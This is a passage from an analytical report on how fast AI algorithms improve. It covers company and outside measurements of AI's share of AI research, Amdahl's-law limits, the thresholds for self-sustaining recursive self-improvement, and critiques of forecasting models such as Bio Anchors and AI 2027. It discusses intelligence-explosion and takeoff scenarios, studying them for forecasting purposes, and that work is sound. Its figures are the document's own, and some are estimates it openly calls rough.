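Such trials would measure σ and λ better than β, because teams respond to a smaller budget within weeks, while ideas become harder to find over years. Even with good experiments, a scenario writer might therefore be able to estimate how much progress would slow immediately after a chip shortage began, but remain uncertain about the longer decline.

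### How far efficiency can still rise

In the idea-production equation, efficiency rises without limit as long as research input keeps growing. This cannot be literally true, because training a capable model will always take some computation.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden give the most explicit estimate of the room left for algorithmic improvement, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Even the low end would exceed the 22,000-fold gain, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023. The ends of the range differ by a factor of ten billion, so it is a judgement about what might be possible rather than a measurement. It should carry about as much weight as the internal poll behind the limit in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model.

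Human learning offers a rough benchmark for the efficiency of AI training. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. In 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, a person would then use 10²⁴ operations to learn everything an adult expert knows. If developers needed 10²⁷ FLOP to train an AI system with the same abilities, matching human learning would make training 1,000 times more efficient. Given the uncertainty about the brain, the gain could be anywhere from 10-fold to 100,000-fold.

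The comparison shows that learning can take little compute, but it is a poor way to estimate the limit on efficiency. The calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. Human learning also may not be the most efficient kind possible. An AI system can study carefully selected material and share what it has learned with every copy, so developers might eventually need far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

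A ceiling is unlikely to determine the outcome of a scenario that ends in 2030, at least at the rates researchers have measured so far. Reaching a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away would take about 13 years at 2.8-fold a year, or 6 years at Ho's 10-fold a year. To stop 2.8-fold yearly progress by the end of 2030, a ceiling would have to be within about 60-fold of the efficiency developers had reached in late 2026, and nobody has produced evidence of a limit that close. A levelling-off of research staff and experimental compute is a better-supported reason for progress to slow.

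## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

Research effort could keep growing after laboratories stop hiring if AI systems do more of the work. Scenarios in which algorithmic progress accelerates rely mainly on this possibility. In 2026 developers published their first detailed figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Most of these figures, including this one, do not measure how fast algorithms are improving.

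### From code to algorithmic progress

People often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, how fast someone finishes a single task, the output of a whole research team, and the rate of algorithmic progress. The share of code that AI writes can rise greatly while the rate of algorithmic progress stays almost unchanged.

Suppose a research project takes ten days: four to write code, four to run experiments, and two to decide what to test and check the results. If AI writes all the code ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 days. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

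team speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that AI affects and s is how much faster that part becomes. Here p is 0.4 and s is 10, so the team finishes 1.56 times as many projects. Even if writing code took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1.67.

The effect on algorithmic progress is smaller still if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.5 in the idea-production equation, multiplying research effort by 1.56 raises the growth rate of efficiency by 25%.

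| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 100% |
| Speed of writing code | 1× | 10× |
| Projects finished by the team | 1× | 1.56× |
| Yearly efficiency gain, with spare chips | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Yearly efficiency gain, with all chips already in use | 2.8× | 2.8× |

In the last row, researchers finish their code sooner and then wait longer for chips, so they run no more experiments than before. If AI also helps them choose better experiments, the table understates AI's contribution.

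### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Comparing this figure with the share of code written by AI also shows that the share is a poor measure of saved labour. If AI wrote 80% of the code, the remaining 20% was still 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. Some of that remainder is automatically generated code or AI-written code that Anthropic failed to identify, so engineers are probably not typing more than before. But most of the AI's code must be additional to what people used to write, and some of it is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In one case Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made more than 800 fixes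 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, Anthropic would probably not have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

Anthropic has already run into the problem in the calculation above. As engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck. Staff also have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which removes one source of exaggeration. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

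That caution is reasonable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, published in the company's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. But METR's review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Scenario writers should therefore not assume that acceleration begins only with full automation.

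### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index grades each kind of work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

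Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work Claude had done. The measurement therefore relies on Anthropic's own models, and no outsider has repeated it.

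The index also makes the change look more sudden than it was. If AI goes from doing slightly less than "most" of a task to slightly more, the whole task moves from AL3 to AL4. Many small improvements around that boundary could produce much of the jump from under 1% to 26%.

If the tasks Claude leads made up 26% of staff time and now took no human time, and everything else went at its old speed, the staff would produce 35% more (1/0.74). This is a rough upper limit on the gain from those tasks alone. Claude also helps with most of the other work, so the total gain could be larger, but the index does not measure how much time that help saves.

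### Speeding up training code

One of Anthropic's tests is closer to algorithmic research. The company gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

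This is good evidence that AI has improved at a well-defined optimisation task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that readers should use the speed-up only to compare models with each other or with people.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, explains why even a real gain of this kind could have a limited effect. Suppose training requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each used half the compute at the start, making one of them 52 times as efficient would reduce total compute by a factor of only 1.96. Some components, such as the use of a chip's capacity, also have little room to improve. The economists expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such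 as in making models run faster, and least with new architectures. Algorithmic progress could therefore have a "growth spurt" that ends when the easily checked components can't be improved much further.

They found the same uneven pattern in the system cards, or safety reports, for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models generally beat people who were given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems.

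### Choosing what to study

Anthropic has also documented a research result that its AI agents found largely by themselves. The agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

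The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a common problem in efficiency research.

Anthropic then tested whether Claude could choose what to do next in an investigation. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared that suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

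The increase is more informative than the 64%, because all of these moments came from sessions where the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the 64% as evidence that AI contributes to AI progress, but leaves out the 20%. A scenario writer who sees only the 64% could wrongly conclude that AI already has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

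### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Both figures measure how much the agents ran, so eight hours that an agent spends repeating another agent's work still count as a full workday.

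The success rates are more useful. An automated classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Delegating such a task could still save a researcher most of a day, but it would save very little time if the researcher had to watch the agent closely. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took.

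The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

An episode in August suggests that OpenAI had more work waiting than it had chips to run it on. New security rules restricted research on its Astra models, and in the following week researchers allocated 59% fewer chips to reinforcement learning on this class of model. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. If experiments are usually waiting for chips, writing code faster will mostly lengthen the queue. However, one week at one company is little evidence, and researchers may have moved to less valuable experiments just because chips were available.

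OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures. It reports that many of its staff think agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but doesn't estimate by how much.

### What outsiders have measured

All of these figures come from companies that sell the systems they describe. The companies were also candid about many of the limitations, and they had access to records that no outsider could examine.

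Epoch AI used public records of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study the work of 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added these up to get each contributor's daily total.

| Quarter | Days with work worth at least 12 hours | Days with work worth at least 24 hours |
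|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the last column is a sign that AI did part of the work. Its rise since late 2025 is unlikely to be chance. The first quarter is a poor baseline because it includes only 101 working days, compared with 844 in the last quarter. Even in spring 2026, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth of work on three-quarters of their working days, so days above 24 hours are not typical.

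The method has a large margin of error, since the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Codex is a software product, so faster work on it doesn't mean that OpenAI is finding better training methods more quickly.

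Randomised trials address the missing comparison more directly. Developers list tasks they want to do, and researchers randomly choose the tasks for which the developers may use AI. In an influential 2025 trial of this kind, Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. The trial tested tools from early 2025, which predate most of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

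Better AI tools introduced selection bias into a later trial. METR (2026) reported in February that developers in its late-2025 study were holding back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One admitted to leaving out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured gain too small, so a weak result from such a trial can't refute the companies' claims.

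METR has also surveyed technical workers, who reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in early 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's researchers may gain more because they have better models and know how to use them, but both figures are self-reported, without a measured comparison.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

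Even if AI speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI capabilities could go on growing faster and faster with no growth in human labour or compute. The condition multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research effort) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the Rosetta team's method of combining benchmarks. They set the first quantity, r, to 1 because they assume efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year. For the third quantity, they estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds 6.5 points to the index. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

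The economists then estimate the size of the effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. This is less than 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

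That conclusion looks fragile, because the threshold depends on r:

| Returns to research effort (r) | Basis | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues' estimate for the chess program Stockfish | 19% |
| 1 | The economists' own assumption | 15% |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models | 8% |
| 2.1 | Ho's guess that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with research effort growing threefold | 7% |

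A gain of 9% per point would be enough with either of the last two values, but 9% is almost certainly too high. It relies on the self-reported fourfold gain, and it treats a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in total research effort, which also depends on compute. The economists cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort, the gain falls to about 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. I therefore think the conclusion holds for the period since early 2025, although comparing 9% with 15% doesn't establish it.

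This result may not hold for much longer, because an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, it would amount to 15% per point. The economists think the effect is growing, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Much of that increase reflects a low starting point, since the share must have begun below 1%, but agents had clearly come to use a noticeable share of research compute.

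A shortage of compute could still stop the feedback loop if progress depends on scale. The economists describe an extreme case in which automated researchers discover excellent algorithms, but capabilities stop growing until developers acquire more chips. Feedback could also be strong in coding and other easily checked work but add little to AI's abilities elsewhere.

Two of the nine economists were more cautious in a note published by METR (2026). They called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because they found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck.

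Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical about the same trends. It accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding agents and compute to a problem also adds waste and repetition. This friction would explain how agent use could multiply within months while research sped up much less. But the essay's prediction is a forecast, and nobody has measured how much of the agents' work is repetition.

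The speed of AI progress over a single year is poor evidence for or against an accelerating scenario. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models successive generations of AI and compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, the feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid when the feedback is weak, because of other sources such as more chips.

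Better evidence would have to come from the laboratories. The economists ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The economists found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI agents for research, which is one of the most important inputs.

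## How quantitative forecasting models include algorithmic progress

Laboratories publish too little for anyone to measure well how much AI speeds up AI research, but forecasters who want a date for advanced AI still have to put numbers in their models. In influential forecasts since 2020, the assumed starting rate of algorithmic progress has ranged from about 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, and that difference alone can move the forecast date by about eight years. The older models extend a fixed trend, while newer ones calculate the rate from research effort, including effort supplied by AI, so progress can speed up or slow down within the model.

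### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and later forecasters have built on it or disputed it.

Cotra began by estimating how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used the human brain as a guide and made six estimates, or "anchors", which differ widely, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report. The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one brain from birth to age 32, which comes to about 10²⁸ FLOP after adjustments. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra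 then projected how fast compute would get cheaper, how much developers would spend, and how much the compute requirement would fall as algorithms improved.

Under each anchor, algorithmic efficiency improves at a constant rate until it reaches a ceiling. The last two columns show how long this would take at Cotra's rate and if efficiency tripled every year.

| Anchor | Weight | Halving time | Maximum gain | Years to maximum | Years at 3× a year |
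|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3.5 years | 100× | 23 | 4 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 15% | 3 years | 100× | 20 | 4 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 years | 1,000× | 30 | 6 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 30% | 2 years | 1,000× | 20 | 6 |
| Neural network, long tasks | 20% | 2 years | 10,000× | 27 | 8 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 years | 100,000× | 33 | 10 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. At Cotra's rates, the ceilings have no effect for the first twenty years. At 3-fold a year, all of them would stop progress within about a decade, so a forecaster who updates the rate but not the ceilings will predict rapid progress followed by a halt.

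Cotra based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers, but deliberately chose a slower one. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't measure progress on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet, and that such a system might need advances in vision, language and movement at the same time. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts.

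The model's median date was 2052. Forecasters now favour much earlier dates, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the gap to the model's algorithmic term. It draws on John Crox's comparison of the inputs used by Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's figures. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 3-fold in Epoch AI's figures. Measured in orders of magnitude, the efficiency assumption accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute growth.

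By the essay's estimate, the model has to cover about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, starting in 2020.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly efficiency gain | Years to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 1.3× | 21 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 |
| 2.8× | 3× | 13 |
| 3.6× | 3× | 12 |
| 3.6× | 3×, up to a total of 1,000× | 16 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast date eight years earlier, while correcting the growth of compute moves it three years earlier. But in the fourth row, efficiency has to rise more than 300,000-fold, which is above every ceiling Cotra allowed. The last row keeps the ceiling of her most heavily weighted anchor, and there the faster algorithmic rate moves the date only two years earlier instead of six.

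An earlier rerun of Cotra's model produced later timelines even though it assumed faster algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced several of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, expected compute requirements to halve every 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra had assumed. But they also expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 in Cotra's model, and compute to get cheaper more slowly. These two changes outweighed the faster algorithmic progress, and the chance that somebody could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%.

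The two results are compatible. A halving time of 1.6 years is a gain of only 1.5-fold a year, not far from Cotra's own figure, whereas Crox's comparison more than doubled the yearly factor. The superforecasters were also forecasting efficiency on image classification, and only to 2030. How much algorithmic progress seems to matter in a model therefore depends on how widely the modeller varies it.

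### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024) uses a much simpler method in the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays. He adds half an order of magnitude a year for training compute and another half for better algorithms. He expects algorithms to contribute one to three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of two. That range is equivalent to 1.8- to 5.6-fold a year.

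Aschenbrenner's forecast sets no ceiling on algorithmic progress over the years it covers. He accepts that improvements will get harder to find but expects laboratories' growing investment in research to make up for it. His main worry is that developers will run out of new text, since, according to work he cites, a model gains almost nothing from text it has already seen about sixteen times. He thinks new methods will probably solve this, partly because people learn much more from a single textbook than current models do.

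Aschenbrenner separately counts "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, and access to tools. He gives it no yearly rate and leaves it out of his graph of effective compute, though his argument that chatbots will become agents depends on it.

Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year compounds to 100-fold in four years. He based it partly on Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models of 2.8-fold a year, which compounds to about 60-fold. Gundlach's later experiments found 2.1-fold a year, which gives about 20-fold and is inside Aschenbrenner's range. The Rosetta team's later estimate of 6-fold a year, which partly includes post-training, gives about 1,300-fold, just above that range. Aschenbrenner's best guess of 100-fold looks somewhat high by his own accounting. He estimates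 that algorithms contributed one to two orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which also took about four years, and his best guess matches the top of that estimate.

Keeping unhobbling separate turned out to be sensible, because reasoning models arrived later in 2024 and brought a jump of about tenfold on some benchmarks. However, adding unhobbling to a newer estimate of algorithmic progress can count the same gains twice. Ho's guess of tenfold a year, for example, already includes post-training.

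### Research as part of the model

In a fixed trend, efficiency rises on schedule whatever happens to laboratories. Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) keep Cotra's idea of a compute requirement but calculate algorithmic progress from research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a newer model discussed below, describes the structure they share. One turn of the loop goes as follows:

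1. Investment buys chips. Developers divide them between training models, running experiments and running AI systems that do research.
2. Training compute multiplied by efficiency gives effective compute.
3. Effective compute determines what share of research tasks AI can do. The modeller has to choose how much more it takes to automate all of the tasks than to automate the first 20%.
4. Automated work, human work and experiments combine into research input.
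5. The idea-production equation turns research input into higher efficiency, which raises effective compute in the next turn.

GATE also models the wider economy, so AI's output helps pay for the next round of chips. The equation in the last step has no upper limit, but progress slows whenever research input stops growing.

Most of the drama happens in the fourth step. If tasks are complements, the ones that still need people limit the whole project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for that limit in a similar model. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can rise to at most

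(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what the human staff would produce alone. GATE's central value for σ is 0.61 and the top of its range is 0.83. At σ = 0, tasks cannot replace one another at all.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.7× |
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× | 59× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× | 760,000× |

At the central value of the elasticity, automating a fifth of research less than doubles research output, and output rises greatly only when few human tasks remain. The elasticity affects output even more than the automated share does, and nobody has measured it for AI research with any precision. A scenario in which AI does "half of AI research" could therefore have twice the research output or nearly sixty times as much.

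Davidson's starting rate for algorithmic progress was about as low as Cotra's. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts his original date at 2040. Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's figures for compute and efficiency and got 2030. Using the 2043 date, adding the entire feedback loop moved the median ten years earlier, and correcting the starting rates moved it another thirteen. GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

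### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, expresses AI's contribution as a research speed-up multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that a laboratory makes two years of algorithmic progress in one. The yearly gain is raised to the power of the multiplier, so a 3-fold gain becomes 9-fold with a multiplier of 2 and about 59,000-fold with a multiplier of 10. Aschenbrenner's prediction that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year amounts to a multiplier of 10.

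The multiplier speeds up algorithmic progress but not the purchase of chips. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, a multiplier of 2 makes effective compute grow only 40% faster, measured in orders of magnitude per year. A forecaster who simply multiplies an old trend also overlooks that a laboratory that does ten years of research in one uses up ten years' worth of the easier ideas.

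The AI 2027 scenario drew on a quantitative forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder. The blogger titotal called the forecast's model "bad" in a long critique. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters conceded important limitations and a few errors. Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters say such revisions are normal in a young field and that 30% is still a lot.

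The forecast also allowed for a curve on which each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the last. Such a curve can determine the result regardless of the starting horizon. In the OECD's accelerating branch, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months whether it started at one minute or one day. The forecasters use the curve because they expect AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the trend must shoot upward at some point. Even if they are right, that doesn't determine when this happens or how quickly the doubling time shrinks beforehand. Their newer model lets users choose an ordinary exponential instead.

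The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a laboratory's coding. The model starts from the trend in METR's task horizons and adjusts it for slower growth in chips and staff, help from AI, and horizon doublings that get easier. In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, it improves itself without human help. Capability levels off at an assumed limit of intelligence. In some simulations, progress stalls well before superintelligence unless the laboratory gets more compute.

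The change of model moved the forecast date of full coding automation about three to five years later. With median settings, the old model gave 2027 to 2028 and the new one gives 2032. The forecasters attribute most of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and say that new evidence about the world mattered less. A date used in a scenario can therefore shift by years without any change in AI itself.

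Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, kept his own forecast at 2030 when the old model produced a median of December 2028, because he expected the model to have undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The new model gives late 2030 with his parameters, and he has again adjusted the date later, to mid-2032, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. One reason is that the model assumes progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, while he suspects that good training data will be harder to get.

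He adjusts the other way for the period after coding is automated. The model gives a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of that point. He raises this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on this period than on the date of automated coding, and doesn't trust it very much on either.

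### The threshold at r = 1

Forethought's researchers have concentrated on what happens after AI has taken over all of the research while the supply of compute stays fixed. At that point more efficient AI means more research from the same chips, so research input rises in proportion to efficiency. The idea-production equation then reduces to

efficiency growth = k × (efficiency)^(β × (r − 1))

where r is the returns to research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of 2^(β × (1 − r)). If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and shorter. If it is below 1, they get longer.

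Suppose that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | Gain after one year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.2 months | 3.8× | about 220× |
| 1 | 6 months | 4× | about 1,000× |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 4.2× | about 65,000× |

With r at 1.2, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 7.5 years. In reality, it would hit a ceiling first. Davidson and Houlden's range for that ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Efficiency would reach the low end after 5.6 years and the high end after 7.3, so the ceiling's position within that range would change the timing by less than two years.

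The third column shows why an acceleration would be hard to see coming. After a year of fully automated research, the fading and explosive cases differ by about 10%, far less than the error in any existing measurement of efficiency. Forecasters would have to estimate r beforehand, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, which comes from image recognition, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the simulations for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

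Historical rates are also an unreliable guide to r, because many past gains depended on growing compute. Forethought's doubling times for efficiency were about 7 months with compute growth and 13 months without it. Dividing each rate by the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year, gives an r of roughly 1.4 with compute growth and 0.7 without it. The periods don't match exactly, so neither figure is very reliable, but the correction is large enough to move r from above the threshold to below it.

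The correction could also go the other way if, as Forethought suggests, more compute makes new kinds of algorithm useful and easier to recognise. Automated researchers who started with training runs of 10³² FLOP might then find many methods that they could not find with runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objects to focusing on efficiency at all. It expects that if an acceleration comes, better research taste will drive it, because once coding is automated, compute for experiments is scarce, and a researcher with good taste gets more out of each experiment. In its fastest simulations, better taste is enough to produce the acceleration without extra chips or better coding. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. There is a historical record of efficiency, though a patchy one, while evidence on AI's research taste is only beginning to accumulate.

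### What scenario writers can take from the models

The best argument for these models is that other people can find and correct their errors, as happened with Cotra's. Because she had written down a rate for algorithmic progress, others could compare it with new data, identify it as the main error, change it and rerun the model. They couldn't do this with a scenario whose only description of progress is that methods "continue to improve". The inputs can also be tested long before the final date can. By 2023, Hadshar could report that the superforecasters' figures for chip prices and for the cost of the largest training run were wrong, only a few months after they had made them.

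The forecast dates deserve less weight. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses, but a median of "November 2029" does not show this. For example, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that her model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic efficiency as a single value rather than a range that changes over time.

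Correcting a model does not confirm it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes as encouraging the fact that Davidson's model gives 2030 with newer inputs, which matches current opinion. But AGI had not arrived when the essay appeared, so the match shows only that the model can reproduce what forecasters already believe. These models are also not independent, since Davidson's model and GATE both use Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement, and much of the data behind the newer estimates comes from Epoch AI.

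A scenario writer who uses the loop has to decide things that a story could otherwise skip, such as what happens to research when investment falls, or which tasks still need people. The writer can use this structure without accepting the model's forecast date, just as the tournament's superforecasters didn't accept the output of Cotra's model. With their own inputs, the model gave a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by that year at just under 4%, under a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year.

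## A worked scenario to 2030 in which compute growth slows

While training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, a scenario writer can extend the past rate of algorithmic progress without asking what produced it. If compute growth slows, the writer has to decide whether algorithmic progress slows too. Over four years, that decision alone can change the estimate of effective compute more than tenfold.

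### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a very strong link between compute and algorithmic progress. In their version of the idea-production equation, the only research input is the compute spent on experiments, with no term for human researchers or AI agents. The model therefore rules out runaway acceleration in which AI improves algorithms without more chips. They call this assumption contestable.

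If experimental and training compute grow at the same steady rate, the model reduces to

growth of task horizon = 0.454 × (1 + r) × growth of compute

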